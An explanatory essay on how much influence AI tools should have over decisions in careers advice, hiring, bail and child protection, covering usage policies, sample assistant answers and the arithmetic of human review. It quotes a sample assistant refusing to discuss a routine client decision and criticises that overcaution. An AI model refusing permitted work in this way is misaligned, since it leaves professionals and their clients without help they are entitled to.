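According to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an earlier version of the policies, from October 2025, banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The new wording applies to people who build or offer tools that give others such advice, which makes it clearer that the ban is not aimed at a doctor or lawyer who consults the assistant for her own work.

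Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has more detailed requirements for the reviewer. The current version is effective from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. A qualified person with the authority to change a "High-risk AI Recommendation" must meaningfully review it before anyone gives it to a client as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the recommendation, and a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. Anthropic's customer must also tell the client clearly that AI produced the recommendation.

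Anthropic's high-risk requirements previously applied only to consumer-facing outputs, according to its *Usage policy update*. A service might have argued that they did not cover a recommendation that only its own staff would read. The new requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation in specific areas, including medicine, credit and insurance. Anthropic says they are meant to protect people whose health, livelihood or access to education is at stake. A careers service would do well to follow them even when it is unsure whether they cover a particular question.

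For some decisions, Anthropic does not consider human review a sufficient safeguard. It prohibits customers from using its models even to suggest whether to detain, prosecute or sentence someone, although it may agree on different terms with some government customers. Without such an agreement, a bail judge may not ask Claude for a recommendation, even if she would review it carefully.

These rules govern how customers use an answer, but they don't settle what the assistant should write. Neither company's rules on human review would prevent the assistant from giving the adviser a one-word verdict if she is qualified and reviews it properly. Developers cover the assistant's own behaviour in separate guidance. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. In the constitution it published for Claude in January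 2026, Anthropic asks the model to match its confidence to the evidence and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic also warns against assuming that an unhelpful answer is safe.

Publishing such guidance doesn't guarantee that models follow it. In Okumura's experiment, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic usually gave advice without mentioning that something other than AI might explain the figures.

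### Four answers to the adviser

The simplest response to the adviser's question is a verdict.

> I would recommend the digital skills course. She has been out of work for a long time before, and many employers now expect applicants to be comfortable with computers. The placement would probably lead back to the same kind of insecure job.

This saves the adviser time, and it would serve the client well if it were right. But it doesn't show the adviser what the answer depends on. If she has forgotten about the reading difficulty, these sentences won't remind her. The last sentence also assumes that the client wants to leave this kind of work, and she may not.

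The assistant could instead set out both options.

> The course could open up more jobs, but it takes three months and probably involves a lot of reading. The placement could give her a recent reference, which would help after a dismissal, but it may not lead to a permanent job. From what you've told me, I slightly prefer the placement. I'd prefer the course if she wants office work and can manage the reading.

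Now the adviser has something to compare with her own knowledge, and the mention of reading may prompt her to use it. The client benefits from that only if the assistant happens to name the right drawback. A long list of considerations would help less, because an adviser with little time might skip to the preference at the end and treat it as a verdict.

Another possibility is to ask for the missing facts.

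> Which of the two would she prefer, and why? Can she comfortably read the course material? Why did she lose her last job? If you don't know, it may be worth asking her before you decide.

These questions prompt the adviser to go back to the client, who can then say what she wants from work. They also bring out private information that neither the file nor the assistant contains. But they take extra time, and users will soon abandon an assistant that asks ten questions before every answer.

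A question is worth asking if the answer could change the recommendation. In an invented example, 100 clients have files like the former cleaner's. The course is right for 70 of them and the placement for 30, so an assistant that recommends the course to everyone is right 70 times. Twenty of the 100 read with difficulty, and the placement is right for 18 of those 20. If the assistant asks about reading, it can recommend the placement to these 20 and the course to the other 80. It is then right for 18 of the first group and 68 of the second, or 86 in total. Asking about something unrelated to the choice would leave the total at 70.

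Finally, the assistant could refuse.

> I can't advise on decisions about individual clients. Please use your professional judgement or speak to your manager.

If the assistant refuses to answer, the adviser can't be misled by bad advice, but she also learns nothing about either option. She will do whatever she would have done anyway, which could mean booking the course because the employer's software recommends it. Refusal makes more sense if she asks for something nobody should do, such as ranking two clients by nationality. If the assistant has no evidence for estimating the chance that the course will help, it should decline to give a figure but still discuss the choice.

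### A firm answer or a cautious one

People who want assistants to be cautious worry that professionals will follow a firm answer too readily. Faulty advice from ChatGPT misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. Van Zyl argues that psychologists who turn to AI suggestions too early stop forming their own ideas about what is wrong with a patient. His clearest evidence is the Polish study of bowel examinations, so his concern about psychologists is plausible but unproven.

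However, a cautious assistant may withhold knowledge the client needs. In the trial of kidney cases, doctors missed many more diagnoses by rejecting GPT-5's correct suggestions than by accepting its wrong ones. An adviser with hundreds of clients may know little about hospital kitchens or digital training. If the assistant attaches too many warnings to a good recommendation, she may rely on her own guess instead.

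Which worry matters more depends on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose the adviser alone makes the right choice for 60 of 100 clients. She always follows the assistant's firm answers but follows only half of its cautious ones, and she can't tell which of the cautious ones are right.

| | Assistant right for 80 clients | Assistant right for 50 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 60 | 60 |
| Firm answer | 80 | 50 |
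| Cautious answer | 70 | 55 |

The cautious answer reduces both the damage from a bad assistant and the benefit of a good one. Nobody has given the adviser the figure she would need to tell whether the assistant is good or bad at answering her question.

An assistant's caution could be more useful if it varied with the case. "I'd recommend the placement instead if she has trouble reading" gives the adviser something to check, whereas "It depends on her circumstances" is true of every client and doesn't help the adviser decide when to trust the answer. An assistant could be firm when the kind of changes that Vardi and Sedoc tested wouldn't alter its recommendation, and ask a question when one more fact would reverse it. For the former cleaner, that would mean asking about her reading and her wishes, then giving a provisional preference with a reason. Vardi and Sedoc leave to future research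 how such information would best help people decide.

The three 2026 papers tested what models write but didn't measure what professionals did with the answers. The case for asking questions first is therefore an argument, supported by the finding that people accept wrong advice from a simulated AI less often when the design makes them think. Researchers could test it directly by giving careers advisers written cases that leave out one decisive fact, such as a client's difficulty with reading. They would randomly assign each adviser to one of the four kinds of answer, let her request more information about the client, and record whether she asked for the missing fact and what she finally recommended. They should also include some cases with nothing important missing, because otherwise an assistant that asks questions about every client could look better than it is.

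## How can an organisation set the limit for a given decision?

Managers have to decide in advance how much influence an AI tool may have over each kind of decision, though an adviser can choose how to question it. Researchers disagree about where to set that limit. Some would restrict professionals' freedom to overrule a good tool, some would keep predictions about individuals out of certain decisions, and others would set a different limit for each decision.

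### Less discretion, or no prediction

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who often overruled a hiring test hired worse workers, and suggested that firms limit this discretion and give the test more weight. A firm could do so without banning overrides, perhaps by allowing each manager a fixed number or accepting only reasons that someone else can verify. Meehl, who compared professionals with formulas in 1954, would have recorded how often a professional is right when she claims that a case is different, and ignored such claims if the formula had the better record.

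Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains why formulas do so well in such comparisons. Researchers usually score predictions by their average accuracy over many people. Suppose 30% of clients with a certain record find work within six months. If the score is the average squared error, the best prediction p for all of them is the one that minimises

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p².

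The minimum is at p = 0.3, the rate in the group. As long as the future resembles the past, a person with the same facts can hardly do better than a formula based on a correct count of past cases. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of how to score decisions largely determines which procedure scores best.

Recht's argument covers questions that have a few possible answers, rely on facts a computer can read, and lead to results that people are content to judge on average. It assumes that the professional and the formula have the same facts, so it does not cover cases where one has information the other lacks. Recht warns against removing discretion in other cases, because a doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out.

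Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, start from the opposite presumption. They use the term predictive optimisation for decisions about individuals that rest on machine-learned predictions of what those individuals will do or experience. The term covers the Flemish employment service's score when counsellors use it to decide whom to help, but not the fixed points system in Greece. The researchers examined eight tools, including the hiring software HireVue and the Allegheny County hotline's score, for seven flaws:

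- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision;
- the outcome in the data may differ from what the organisation cares about;
- the tool's clients may differ from the people it learned from;
- people's futures are hard to predict;
- mistakes may harm some groups more than others;
- clients may have no effective way to contest the result;
- people may change their behaviour just to get a better score.

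They found some evidence of every flaw in every tool, although much of it was partial or circumstantial. One of their examples is a proposal by other researchers to give fewer hip and knee replacements to patients who are likely to die within a year. Reassigning the riskiest 10% of operations would avoid 10,512 futile ones but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

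Wang and colleagues would presume such a tool illegitimate until its developer had answered each objection, but they do not propose a complete ban. They would expect stronger answers when the consequences are severe, the client has no alternative or the decision imposes a burden such as detention. As alternatives to prediction, they suggest simple rules that the public can debate, such as giving scarce Covid vaccines first to older people and health workers, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

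The main difficulty is that human judgement has several of the same flaws. Bail judges cannot know what a defendant will do either, and most of them did worse than their court's tool. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative, including abandoning the decision, would cause other serious harm.

### Six questions to ask in order

*Chief Talent Officer* sets a limit for each type of decision, which it calls an "AI influence ceiling". A personnel manager might let AI do most of the work on a list of common questions about company policy but give it very little influence over a dismissal, although her job and skills are the same. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would first ask whether an algorithm suits the decision at all. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) also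 proposes questions to answer before using a predictive tool, and Wang and colleagues list 27 such questions.

Six questions cover most of the factors that the evidence shows are important. They use the four degrees of influence described earlier, in which a tool may assist, inform, recommend or determine.

| Question | Answer that calls for caution | What the organisation should then do |
|---|---|---|
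| Is there a measurable right answer? | No | Let the tool supply facts but no recommendation |
| Has anyone tested the tool on clients like these? | No | Test it before staff see its output |
| Does the professional have relevant private information? | Often | Have her decide, preferably before she sees the recommendation |
| How grave is an error, and can anyone undo it? | Grave or permanent | Lower the limit and spend more on review |
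| Can the client contest the result? | No | Allow no automatic adverse decisions |
| Does the choice turn on values? | Yes | Leave the choice to the client or to whoever answers for the policy |

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because nobody can test a tool's accuracy unless the decision has a measurable right answer. But managers should not average the answers to these questions, because a very accurate tool may still leave a wrongly refused client with no way to correct her record.

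Testing a tool elsewhere is often a poor substitute for testing it on the organisation's own clients. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County bail trial, used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and Wang and colleagues report that courts there detained too many people as a result. An organisation can avoid this risk by running the tool in the background and comparing its output with what happens to clients.

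The test must be larger when errors are serious. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, a service would need to test about 2,995 independent cases and find no serious errors, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). Cases from the same office may not be independent, because they can share a fault such as a badly designed form, so the service could need to test more.

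Clients may want to contest a decision even when few decisions are wrong. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants valued a right to appeal about as much when the system made errors in 10% of cases as when it made them in 30%. Appeals use up some of the money that automation saves, because somebody has to explain the decision, show the client her data and review her case.

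A decision can have a measurable result and still turn on values, as in the pupil's choice between accountancy and youth work.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations between two options, and 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these but also changes 3% of the 900 right ones, which spoils 27. She removes 13 errors overall, leaving 87. With e as the tool's error rate, c as her catch rate and f as the share of right ones that she spoils, as before,

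errors removed per 1,000 = 1,000 × [e × c − (1 − e) × f].

The review does harm once she spoils more than 40 of the 900 right recommendations, or about 4.4%.

The more accurate the tool, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can make before the review does more harm than good. If only 50 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer is as good as before, she corrects 20 of them but changes about 28 correct ones to wrong ones, so the same review now adds errors overall.

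Asking the reviewer to be stricter may not help, as with the more suspicious adviser earlier. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from her general readiness to object. If the reviewer of the original 1,000 recommendations became readier to object, and corrected 60 errors but made 54 correct recommendations wrong, the total number of errors would fall by only six.

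Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a rule for when it is worth paying for. In slightly different notation, review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − k / L,

where q is the chance that the tool is right, r is the chance of an error after review, and k and L are again the costs of checking and of an error. In the original example q is 0.9 and r is 0.087, so k must be less than 1.3% of L. A check that costs €10 is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than about €770.

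Software can sometimes make checking quicker. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who has not responded to a claim. The reviewers checked facts such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. With the assistant, which provided citations, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their average review time fell by more than 25%.

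Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on decisions about American food benefits. The simulation assumes that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check one part of an application, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Checking a specific problem flagged by AI takes five minutes. If 80% of the flags identify real errors and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, 100 flags lead to 64 corrections, an average of under eight minutes of checking per correction.

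Review based only on a risk score cost about seven times as much as review that combined the score with AI flags. But Chohlas-Wood assumed the review times and success rates behind this comparison, so an agency would have to measure its own. The simulated AI also could not flag income that an applicant had never reported.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Suppose the 1,000 recommendations concern a benefit that the service can give to everyone who qualifies. The tool recommends 350 refusals and 650 approvals, and the reviewer corrects the same share of wrong recommendations and overturns the same share of correct ones as before.

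| Tool proposes | Right | Wrong | Reviewer corrects | Reviewer spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 300 | 50 | 20 | 9 |
| Approval | 600 | 50 | 20 | 18 |

Suppose also that a wrong approval does one unit of harm and a wrong refusal does five. When the reviewer checks the proposed refusals, she approves 20 eligible people and nine ineligible ones, which reduces total harm by 20 × 5 − 9 = 91 units. When she checks the proposed approvals, she stops 20 wrong payments but refuses 18 eligible people, which increases total harm by 18 × 5 − 20 = 70 units. The service would therefore do better to pay for reviews of only the 350 proposed refusals than of all 1,000 cases.

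This is the argument for one-sided automation, in which favourable decisions can take effect automatically but a person must make the adverse ones. Some American health insurance laws follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues similarly expect a stronger justification for imposing a burden than for allocating an opportunity, although they admit the distinction is sometimes blurry. The result also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted, because a wrong approval can do serious harm if the client later has to repay money she has spent.

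One-sided automation is a much weaker safeguard when places are scarce. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 150 places on a programme. The tool automatically accepts the 120 with the highest scores, and counsellors choose 30 of the other 880 for the remaining places. If 24 of the 120 should not have been accepted, they take places from 24 people with better claims. Nobody reviewed the acceptances, because they were favourable, and the counsellors cannot reassign places the tool has already filled.

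In such cases, the service should treat the ranking itself as an adverse decision. Counsellors could compare applicants on both sides of the cut-off before confirming any places. If the scores near the cut-off are too unreliable to distinguish between applicants, the service could hold a lottery among those who qualify. With 300 qualified applicants for 150 places, each would have a 50% chance.

### Three decisions

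The table applies the three approaches to decisions in different professions.

| Decision | Restrict discretion where overrides make results worse | Presume against predictive optimisation | Fit the limit to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a training course | The adviser follows the tool unless she has a verifiable reason | No individual predictions without a justification, though a voluntary suggestion needs less of one | The tool recommends and the client chooses |
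| Rejecting a job applicant | The recruiter follows the test, with few exceptions | Minimum requirements, then possibly a lottery | The tool may enforce fixed requirements and rank the rest, but a person rejects |
| Opening a child-protection investigation | No new restriction unless workers' overrides prove worse than the score | No risk score unless the agency can answer the objections | The tool informs and a person decides either way |

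#### Suggesting a training course

A service can measure whether a course helps people find work, but the former cleaner's 30% score doesn't measure that. Her adviser knows she has difficulty reading, and only the client can say what kind of work she wants.

These answers call for caution, but a suggestion does little harm if the client is free to decline it. The service could let the tool send each client a short list of courses, with a note on how much reading each involves. It should also offer the list by phone for clients who struggle to read. Checking every list would probably take more of the advisers' time than the mistakes justify. But if the service can cut the former cleaner's benefits for refusing a course, an adviser should make the decision after talking to her.

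#### Rejecting a job applicant

An employer can measure how long its workers stay but never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. In a study by Harvard Business School and Accenture, which Chief Talent Officer cites, 88% of employers said their hiring process screened out qualified high-skilled candidates who did not match the exact job description. Rejected applicants seldom learn why, so they have few grounds for contesting the decision. Wang and colleagues note that applicants can usually apply to other employers with different criteria, but this protects them less if many employers buy the same software.

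One-sided automation does not help here, because interview places are scarce. The employer could let the tool reject applicants who lack a fixed requirement, such as a driving licence for a driving job, as long as those applicants can correct a mistaken record. For everyone else, the tool could propose a ranking and a recruiter could decide whom to reject. In the hiring experiment, applicants preferred this arrangement to having AI screen people before a human sees them.

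A recruiter with only a CV has little private information, so reading all 450 files the tool rejected in the earlier example might not improve the choice much. She could instead read a random 45, which at two minutes each would take an hour and a half rather than 15 hours. If three of the 45 deserve an interview, perhaps 30 of the 450 do. The sample is small, so the true number could be much higher or lower, but the employer would have a reason to stop rejecting people at that cut-off.

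#### Opening a child-protection investigation

The Allegheny County tool predicts removals from home and repeat reports rather than abuse itself, and both depend partly on the agency and on who makes reports. Wang and colleagues add that the developers first overestimated the tool's accuracy because they had not properly separated the data for building it from the data for testing it. The workers have information from the call that the tool lacks, and they resisted many wrong scores.

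In child protection, an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and damage its trust in social workers, while a missed case can lead to a child's death. Since either choice may harm someone, neither can be treated as the favourable outcome and safely automated. The child can hardly contest a decision to close the report, and someone has to judge how much risk justifies intruding on a family. A social worker should therefore decide whether to investigate. If her decision differs sharply from the risk score, a colleague could review the case, but a low score alone should never be enough to close a report.

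### How limits drift

A limit can change even if the software stays the same. Suppose the reviewer who catches 40% of the errors has 10 minutes per recommendation, and then her workload doubles. With five minutes each, she might catch only 25% of the errors while still making 3% of the correct recommendations wrong. For every 1,000 recommendations, she would then correct 25 and spoil 27. The organisation could still say that a person reviews every case, but her review would make the results slightly worse.

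Managers are also tempted to change the settings when workloads are heavy, as with the CV-screening tool that was switched from summarising CVs to rejecting them. In a 2022 survey by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, 64% of respondents said their automated tools filter out unqualified applicants, according to Chief Talent Officer. Among organisations using such tools, 19% said the tools had overlooked or excluded qualified people.

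To prevent such drift, Chief Talent Officer recommends writing down the limit for each decision and naming someone who can defend it. Managers should approve changes to settings, including the supplier's defaults, as they would any other change in who may decide. Before buying a tool, an employer can ask the supplier whether the software logs these changes and whether recruiters can search the applicants it screened out.

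The organisation should also decide beforehand what to do when reviewers run out of time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* treats reviewers' capacity as a fixed constraint. If no cut-off keeps both the errors and the number of reviews within the agreed limits, the organisation should neither automate the decision nor relax the limits after seeing the test results. An employment service in that position could hire more reviewers or use the tool for fewer decisions. If it shortened the reviews instead, it would need to measure again how many errors reviewers catch.

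Better tools also create pressure to raise the limit. A new test may show that a tool has become more accurate, and perhaps that its reviewers now introduce more errors than they correct. That would be a good reason to change the review, but greater accuracy would not give a rejected applicant a way to contest the result or help the former cleaner's adviser learn what her client wants.
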